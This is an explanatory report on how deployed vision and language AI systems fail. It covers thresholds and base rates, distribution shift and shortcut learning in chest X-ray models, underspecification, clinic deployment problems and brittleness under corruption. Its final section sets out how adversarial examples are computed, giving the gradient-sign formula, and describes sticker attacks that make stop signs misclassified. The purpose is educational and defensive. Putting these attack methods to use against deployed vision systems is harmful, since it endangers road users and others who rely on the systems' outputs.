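# Failures of deployed AI systems: bias, brittleness and error in vision and language applications

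## What counts as a failure of a deployed AI system?

Hospitals, police forces, carmakers and law firms now use machine learning systems that read images, speech and text, and some of their mistakes hurt people. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven on past school buses that still had their stop arms out. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that this happened after an August release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal accident investigator's preliminary account, describes another Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, with a fix already installed. The car sent a remote worker a question about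 whether the bus's signals were active, the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

The two events would look the same to a bystander, but a software update led to the first, and a person's wrong answer came just before the second. Studying only the model, the part that turns an input into an output, is therefore not enough. A deployed system is a model together with its settings, interface, operators and procedures, in use on real cases. A failure is a wrong or harmful result from a deployed system that people are using roughly as intended, whether or not the model alone caused it.

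### How a model learns, and what its score means

A model gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers collect many X-rays and label each one as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers don't write a rule for what pneumonia looks like. Language models learn in much the same way, but they are trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, so the text itself supplies the labels.

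A good match with the training labels proves little, because the model may have memorised them, so developers keep some examples back. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual split into training data to build the model, validation data to choose between versions of it, and test data that developers should not use until the end. Developers then use the average error on the test data to estimate the error on new cases.

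*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together are enough for that estimate to hold: the test data are independent of the model, the test cases are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Developers strain the first condition whenever they reuse a test set to choose the best model, which on its face voids the statistical guarantee, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). For a system in use, though, the condition about the distribution matters most. A test on one hospital's X-rays estimates the error on more X-rays from that hospital. If the next hospital has different scanners or sicker patients, the estimate no longer applies, and this can't be seen from the score. Such a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use is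 called distribution shift.

Even a small shift in the data can make a model much less accurate. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that one group rebuilt its test set by copying the original collection procedure, and well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Newer and more accurate models lost less, which is evidence against the idea that researchers had tuned their models to the old test. The group instead attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs had been gathered.

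According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, rankings of image models carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. So a hospital can learn from a published benchmark which of two image models is probably better, but not how often either will be wrong on its own patients. For language models, even the rankings are doubtful, because developers train the models on huge amounts of internet text and an outsider cannot tell how much of it resembled the test.

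### False alarms, missed cases and the threshold

Most detection systems produce a score and report a match, a finding or an alarm when that score exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Their mistakes are either false positives, which are cases wrongly flagged, or false negatives, which are cases wrongly missed.

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how rare the thing is. Take 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, meaning that the thing sought is present in 100 of them. Suppose the system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and misses 10 cases. It also raises 495 false alarms, because 5% of the other 9,900 cases is a large number. Of 585 alarms, 90 are right, or about 15%. That share is the system's precision. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of true cases caught and *f* for the share of the rest wrongly flagged:

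precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

At a base rate of 10%, the same system would have a precision of 67%. A vendor who advertises a 90% detection rate and a nurse who complains that most alarms are false may both be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't help either. At the example's original base rate, the system is right in about 95% of cases, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%.

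Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a warning model from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The model caught 62% of those cases and wrongly flagged about 12% of the other stays, so its precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Precision also depends on what one counts as a case. The model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and when the researchers judged its predictions hour by hour instead of once per stay, precision fell to about 4%.

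Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. In the invented example, a lower threshold might catch 98% of true cases and wrongly flag 15% of the rest, and a higher one might catch 60% and wrongly flag 1%:

| Threshold | True cases caught | True cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

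The right row depends on the consequences of a missed case and of a false alarm, and on who bears them. The right threshold can also differ between sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the Epic model ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across four US health systems.

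A British example shows what can happen when the people in charge care mostly about missed cases. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system classed 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and that the Home Office began to cancel visas. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the developers tuned the model itself to favour catching cheats, but the procedure around it plainly did little to help people who were wrongly accused.

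### Plain error, brittleness and bias

A single wrong result is enough to establish a plain error. Brittleness and bias are patterns across many cases, so identifying them requires comparing results.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when inputs or conditions change in ways that people handle easily. A change of lighting or pose can cause it in an image classifier, and a misspelling can cause it in a language model. Raji and colleagues cite a Google search feature that could not process negation. When asked what to do during a seizure, it returned a list of things *not* to do.

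Bias is a systematic difference in a system's errors or results between groups of people. In Tuttle and colleagues' sepsis figures, for example, the model missed 65% of cases among patients under 34 and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it missed 33% of cases and wrongly flagged 32% of those without sepsis. (The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its miss rate is a rough estimate.) Calling this difference bias does not imply a motive or settle whether the difference is unfair. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so a doctor might well accept more false alarms there. Other writers use the word more loosely; Suresh and Guttag apply it to almost any source of harm in the making of a model.

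One incident can involve error, brittleness and bias. Suppose a face-matching system matches a grainy night-time photograph to the wrong man, and the police arrest him. The incident alone establishes only that the system made an error. The system is also brittle if it does well on sharp photographs but badly on grainy ones in which a friend would still recognise the suspect. It is biased as well if it makes such mistakes more often with black men than with white men.

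### Where a failure can enter

Developers choose what to predict before they collect any data. Often they cannot measure what they care about, so they use a stand-in, such as arrests in place of crime, or the pain medication a doctor prescribed in place of the pain a patient felt. If the stand-in misrepresents some group, the model will reproduce the distortion. Some targets have no sound stand-in, and better engineering cannot fix systems that try to predict them. Raji and colleagues count attempts to infer criminality from a face among these.

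Failures can also come from data and labels. About 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from India or Pakistan. Adding more pictures may fix a gap like that, but it won't fix bad labels. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more photographs of women. The other has a hiring model that marks women down, and adding more female candidates doesn't help because the labels are biased ratings by human assessors.

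Training can go wrong on decent data too. The model may come to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Or developers may fit one model to groups that need different ones. For example, a blood measure that doctors use to track diabetes varies with ethnicity and sex, so a single model for predicting complications may not work well for any group. Testing often misses these faults. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard face benchmarks. On the benchmark with 4.4%, a system could be wrong about every one of them and still score above 95%. The remedy is subgroup evaluation, reporting errors separately for each relevant group or condition.

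A badly set threshold can make a system fail even when the model is sound, particularly if the buyer does not know there is a threshold to set. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, at its default setting and got 28 false matches between members of Congress and a database of mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and put the advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read. They also report that at least one police client said it had not known that the default needed changing.

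A system can also fail through its interface. In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that owners could silence with a wave of the hand, because the sensor sometimes registered a wave that nobody had made. No gesture detector is perfect, so the design fault was letting one switch off a safety alarm without a backup. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem when they let staff mute repeated alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on the sepsis model. Performance fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 means the scores separate sick patients from well ones no better than chance. The drop probably occurred because an early false alarm silenced the later alert that would have mattered.

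Failures can also come from how people use a system. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches. Judges have used scores meant to predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence, though nobody had tested the scores for that purpose. People who are supposed to check a machine often defer to it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

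Finally, a system that worked last month may fail this month. The developer may release new software, as Waymo did, or an outside supplier may change a component without telling anyone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also lists changes to the collection of documents from which a language model draws its answers, and to the interfaces that connect a model with other software. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes three that would all appear to be a wrong answer from a chatbot: a supplier's unannounced update, an out-of-date document index, and the lack of any check on legal citations. Each needs a different repair, and retraining the model might fix none of them.

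### What falls outside, and what counts as evidence

This report does not count deliberate misuse as a failure. When a fraudster clones an executive's voice to order a bank transfer, the voice software has done what its user wanted. *AI Failures* (Banerjee, 2020) also excludes bad actors. Some cases are less clear. A detective who uploads a poor photograph is misusing the tool in one sense, but he is trying to do the job it was sold for, so the result counts as a failure. The report also excludes ordinary software faults. Bajaj lists the British Post Office's Horizon scandal among AI disasters, but Horizon was a conventional accounting program that did not use a model trained on examples.

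Evidence about failures comes in three main kinds, which support different conclusions. An investigator can use logs, video and testimony to reconstruct a single event step by step. This takes time, and it is easy to read too much into the early stages. The NTSB has published the sequence of events in Austin but has not yet determined the probable cause. The recall report is Waymo's own account of its fault, which it was legally required to file. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the road-safety regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix had worked, since most of the incidents came after it. That query is still open and should not be cited as a finding.

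In a controlled study, researchers decide which cases to count and what the right answer is, and then measure the errors. This lets them calculate error rates, which they cannot do by investigating a single event. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits and found that between 13% and 26% of the sepsis model's alarms were right, depending on the health system. Because the results varied this much, a figure from one health system may not hold at another hospital. A rate also cannot establish that the model harmed a particular patient.

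An allegation in a lawsuit is weak evidence that a system failed. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which facts to include, the defendant may dispute all of them, and if the parties settle, no judge tests them. Allegations are still worth reading because they are sometimes the first public sign of a problem, and the case may make internal documents public. A court's findings are much stronger evidence, though a ruling on who must pay may not explain the technical cause.

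Public collections of incidents mix different kinds of events. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported archive, asks people to submit an event even when they doubt that it qualifies. This is a sensible way to avoid missing incidents, but it means that an entry is a claim that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and the claim still needs to be checked.

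## Why do models that pass their tests fail in a new hospital?

Medical imaging provides some of the best-controlled evidence on distribution shift, because researchers can run one model on X-rays from several hospitals and compare the results. The best-known studies, from 2018 to 2020, used networks that were small by today's standards. Their main finding was that the models relied partly on differences between hospitals that had nothing to do with disease, which larger networks can do too.

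### A network that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one copy of a standard image network on the NIH's X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both. They then tested each copy on new patients, some from the hospitals that supplied its training data and some from elsewhere. Testing a model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it is called external validation.

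They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
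| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models did clearly worse outside their training hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The model in the bottom row, trained on both hospitals, had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled patients, but within either hospital it did about as well as a model trained there alone. The improvement appeared only when the test mixed patients from the two hospitals. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so the hospital is a strong predictor of the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

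To test whether the X-rays revealed which hospital they came from, the researchers trained another network to identify the source of each image. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH's test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image could each identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network detected subtle differences in image processing or file compression, which a radiologist would have no reason to notice.

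This proved that the clue was available. To test whether the pneumonia model had used it, they assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the hospitals. A more uneven split strengthened the clue, which raised the model's score on new patients from the two hospitals and lowered its score in Indiana. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

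The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The true value behind that 0.641 could plausibly lie between 0.55 and 0.73. Part of the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates also came from labelling, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive even when the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

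### How a pneumonia rate becomes a clue

In an invented example, Hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and each hospital uses its own style of left-right marker.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 990 |

Suppose a model uses only the marker and gives every image from hospital A a higher score than every image from hospital B. It gives the higher score to 300 of the 310 patients with pneumonia (97%) and 700 of the 1,690 without it (41%). Because the model has only two possible scores, its AUC is (1 + 0.97 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.78, a respectable result even though it ignores the lungs. Within either hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

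A real model would combine the marker with what the lungs look like. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At Hospital A, the odds of pneumonia start at 300 to 700, and the shadow raises them to 1,500 to 700, a probability of 68%. At Hospital B, they start at 10 to 990 and rise to 50 to 990, or 5%. Both probabilities are correct, so the model's high test score is justified. Hospital C, which uses the same markers as A, then installs the model. Only 1% of Hospital C's patients have pneumonia, so the model gives patients with the shadow a score of 68% when their real risk is about 5%.

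Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia model trained on data from two hospitals, setting the threshold for each test so that the model caught at least 95% of cases. On pooled patients from those hospitals, it wrongly flagged 29% of the people without pneumonia. On patients from Indiana, where it had not been trained, it wrongly flagged 77%, and precision fell from 28% to 1.3%. Some of that fall in precision was due to pneumonia being much rarer in Indiana.

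A hospital that builds a model from its own X-rays can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward patients from emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

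Some shortcuts work in every hospital but are useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so the tube predicts a collapsed lung almost anywhere. A model that relied on the tube would do well in external validation but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 models and the joined datasets

In Zech's data, the source of an image was a strong clue to the diagnosis. In 2020, researchers trained many COVID-19 models on data in which the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because they had taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of marker, therefore predicted the disease.

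DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. For infected patients they used an online collection of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. For uninfected patients they used the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. They assembled a second dataset, entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, that they expected to be cleaner. But even in that dataset, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years.

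DeGrave and colleagues trained models to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from each of two datasets, then tested them on both. The models' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, so a different definition of the disease is unlikely to explain it.

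DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced each result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted left-right markers, arrows drawn for publication, and the edges of the picture. Such maps are only suggestive, so the researchers also edited images directly. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and all but a few had a smaller effect.

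External validation can miss this fault because it exposes a shortcut only if the link between the clue and the diagnosis does not hold at the new hospital. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in front of the scanner, and the difference was similar in both datasets. The networks could also identify a patient's sex at a new hospital. If more men than women were infected at both places, a model that used sex as a clue would score better at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that about half of their models' performance came from clues that did not carry over to the new hospital and some of the rest from clues that did, with only a minority reflecting the disease.

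Janizek, quoted in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, thought that the design of the network had made little difference and that better data had made a lot. He and DeGrave recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. A later comparison supports them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one model on COVIDx, a popular public collection, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where infected and uninfected patients had come from the same hospitals in the same months. They then tested both on three other datasets:

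| Training data | Internal AUC | AUC on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Anyone who chose between these models by their internal scores would have picked the wrong one. An AUC of 0.78 is modest, but it is probably a more realistic estimate than a perfect score of how well a model can detect COVID-19 from a chest X-ray.

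Zhang and colleagues also explained why cropping out the markers does not solve the problem. They took X-rays with no abnormal findings, altered the sharpness of half of them, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. Although its training included no X-rays labelled as COVID-19, the network separated infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84, because the two groups' images differed in sharpness. On the three other datasets, its AUC was close to 0.5. The researchers repeated the training with five network designs from 2014 to 2022, and all of them, including the newest, detected the altered sharpness perfectly.

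*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews machine learning models for COVID-19 on chest X-rays or CT scans. A search for every paper describing such a model in the first nine months of 2020 returned 2,212 papers, of which 61 were relevant and well enough documented to review in detail. Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Some developers had used children as the uninfected group, so their model could score well by telling children from adults. Only 13 papers reported an external validation, and in one of those the "external" data included the images used for training.

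The review is strong evidence about a rushed body of research but much weaker evidence about harm, because it covered papers rather than products and did not find that hospitals had used these models to treat anyone.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models trained in the same way on the same images often fail in different ways, so the data alone do not explain the failures. Training starts from random numbers, and developers usually treat the choice of those numbers as a technicality.

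Researchers trained ten copies of a Google model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The copies differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the last stage of training. They performed almost identically on the standard test, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that had supplied none of the training images. The standard test had 3,712 photographs and the new camera's set had only 287, but the smaller sample doesn't easily explain the extra variation. Two copies whose scores had indicated nearly the same level of risk on the familiar cameras indicated different levels on the new one.

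D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They compare it to having fewer equations than unknowns. If all you know is that *x* + *y* = 10, the values could be 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, and both pairs pass a test that checks only the sum. In the pneumonia example, a model can put more weight on the shadow or more on the marker and score about the same at Hospitals A and B. The random numbers used in training determine which version Hospital C gets.

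Photographs of everyday objects allow a more precise measurement. The team trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, and their average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pretraining on more data reduced the problem but did not remove it. A larger model that had first trained on a much bigger set of images reached 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated pictures, but the spread between copies was still eight times as wide as on the ordinary pictures.

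The retinal experiment shows that when a supplier retrains a model and gets the same test score, the new version may not behave like the old one on a hospital's own scanner. It does not establish that any of the ten copies was unsafe. The same applies to differences between patients. Copies of a skin-disease model varied in accuracy on one skin type more than chance would readily explain, though the team called that result exploratory.

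### An accurate model in a badly lit clinic

Google's retinopathy work in Thailand shows that a shift in the data can cause problems even when the model gives few wrong answers. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be read, which could take ten weeks. Google's system was meant to give a reading in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system.

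MIT Technology Review described the results in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set the system to reject any image below a certain quality, a sensible precaution because a guess from a blurred image could lead to a patient losing their sight. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

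Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and they lost time trying to retake or edit it. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning, and a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

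An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected images would show none of this. The model did well on accuracy in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme. The study was prospective, meaning that the model read images as patients came in, not from an archive. The model caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, while the regional specialists who read the same images caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. A specialist checked every image as a safeguard, so the study did not test the model working alone.

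The same programme could be accurate and still be awkward to use in clinics. The study enrolled its patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before the account of the nurses' difficulties came out, so the dates don't support the idea that the programme failed first and was then fixed.

The model is still in use. Google says it has supported more than 600,000 screenings, and the company is licensing it to partners in India and Thailand. This is evidence that clinics find the system worth having, but it doesn't show how many images the system still rejects.

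### How far has the gap closed?

Recent studies take more precautions. Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, trained a model to sort X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. Their training data included the two public collections that DeGrave and colleagues had combined to reproduce the shortcut. Masoomi's team excluded children, removed the duplicates they could identify, and processed every image the same way before merging the collections. The model's accuracy was 96.8% on public images and 93.7% on images from a hospital in Kuwait that had supplied no training data.

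A loss of three points is encouragingly small, but the Kuwaiti test used only 320 X-rays, so its result is uncertain by nearly three points either way. The researchers had selected those X-rays from about 1,000, excluding mixed infections, unclear diagnoses and badly obscured lungs, all of which a working hospital has to deal with. They also haven't yet checked the model for shortcuts. Given DeGrave's results, a good score at one new hospital is not enough to rule them out.

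Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, try to prevent shortcuts during training by penalising a network whenever the areas that influence its answer lie more outside the lungs than inside them. On one widely used network, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases caught, from 0.899 to 0.931. Both figures come from a single pooled public collection, so they don't show whether the method helps at a new hospital. The team also made altered copies of the scarcer images before dividing the collection into training and test sets, so versions of the same X-ray may have ended up in both, which would inflate the scores. The penalty also doesn't address differences in sharpness within the lungs, which Zhang and colleagues had shown to be enough for a shortcut.

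The performance gap can be small when developers collect data on sick and healthy patients from the same places, as it was for the Henry Ford model in 2023. The Thai study is better evidence that a model can match specialists in ordinary clinics, because it followed patients in real time. Neither result can be assumed to hold at another hospital, because the size of the gap depends on the hospital as much as on the model. Similarly, the right threshold for Epic's sepsis model varied from one health system to another.

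## How small a change in the input can break a model?

Moving a model to another hospital changes the scanners, patients and file formats at once. Much smaller changes can also cause errors. Natural corruption is the blur, noise and poor lighting that ordinary cameras produce. A deliberate perturbation is a change calculated to make the model fail. Rewording changes how a question is phrased but not its meaning.

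### Blur, noise and compression

Researchers measure the effect of corruption by damaging copies of a standard set of pictures with blur, noise or fog, then comparing a model's accuracy on the originals and the copies. ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the ImageNet photographs, made this a routine test, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Accuracy can drop by a large amount, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated pictures.

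Blur is particularly harmful because many image models rely on texture. Blur removes fine detail such as fur or fabric but leaves the rough outline, which is usually enough for a person to recognise a dog.

Vision-language models, a newer kind of system that answers questions about pictures, can lose more accuracy from slight changes to a picture than from damage that looks severe to a person. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that resampling a picture to a larger size or slightly distorting its geometry lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points, while heavy noise and compression often had little effect. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, found that compression and motion blur sharply degraded the models they tested. The two results concern different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a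 buyer can't assume that a robustness result for one model holds for another. High accuracy on clean pictures isn't much of a guide to robustness either, since *Edge Reliability Gap* cites a benchmark in which the two were only weakly correlated.

Even accuracy on damaged pictures can be misleading, because it can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and blur then turns eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, but at least 16 answers have changed. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this effect and notes that mild corruption sometimes raises a model's score. For a car's camera in glare or fog, the changed answers matter more than overall accuracy.

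### Changes calculated to cause an error

Random noise rarely pushes a model in the direction that would hurt it most. Somebody with access to the model's internals can calculate that direction. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and on a gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight change in each of the model's internal numbers. An attacker leaves the model alone and calculates the gradient for the pixels instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the basic formula for the change to add to the picture:

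η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the model's internal numbers and *J* the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, as +1 or −1, and ε sets the step size. Every pixel value therefore changes by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Researchers call the resulting picture an adversarial example.

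The change to each pixel value can be tiny because a picture has so many values. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If the picture has *n* values and the weights have an average size of *m*, an attack that changes each value by ε, in whichever direction does the most damage, moves the total by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, each value contributes only 0.00007 on average, but together they move the total by about 10.5. If the model converts its total into a probability with the standard logistic function, that is enough to turn 99% into less than 1%. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, because it would push some values up and others down. If the weights are all about the same size, the noise would typically shift the total by 0.00007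 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this simple model for the same attack to work. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, changed how a well-known network classified a photograph. A much larger ε still left handwritten digits readable, but another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

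Adding altered digits to the training data, a defence known as adversarial training, cut that error rate to 17.9%. Adding random noise instead left it at 86% to 90%. Adversarial training still works in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against other types of attack. Many other defences have failed. One team examined thirteen published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them.

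### Stickers on stop signs

Fooling a model by changing an object in the street is harder than by changing an image file, because a camera sees the object from different distances and angles and in different light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a pattern that would work on average across many photographs and simulated views of a sign. They limited it to patches that could pass for graffiti and to colours that a printer could reproduce. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In one version of the attack, the classifier labelled a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

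These experiments did not test any carmaker's system, though they became a famous warning about self-driving cars. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers that they had built themselves and had full access to. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tried published sticker attacks on four car models without access to the software. All four were from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack they tested, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although an attack worked every time against one function of one system.

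The cars' memory probably explains part of the difference. Once these systems had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until the car passed it, so an attacker hiding a sign had to fool the camera at every moment on the approach. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only about 12% of the time. The same memory makes it easier to get a car to detect a fake sign, because the attack has to succeed only once.

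There is little evidence that mathematical attacks of this kind have caused harm outside the laboratory. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), who draw partly on that work in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, report that there are still relatively few documented incidents because phishing and stolen passwords are cheaper and more reliable. In an industry survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), three respondents (2.1%) described an attack that evaded a model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) collected eight supposedly real-world cases, some of them from research papers that described their own attacks as practical.

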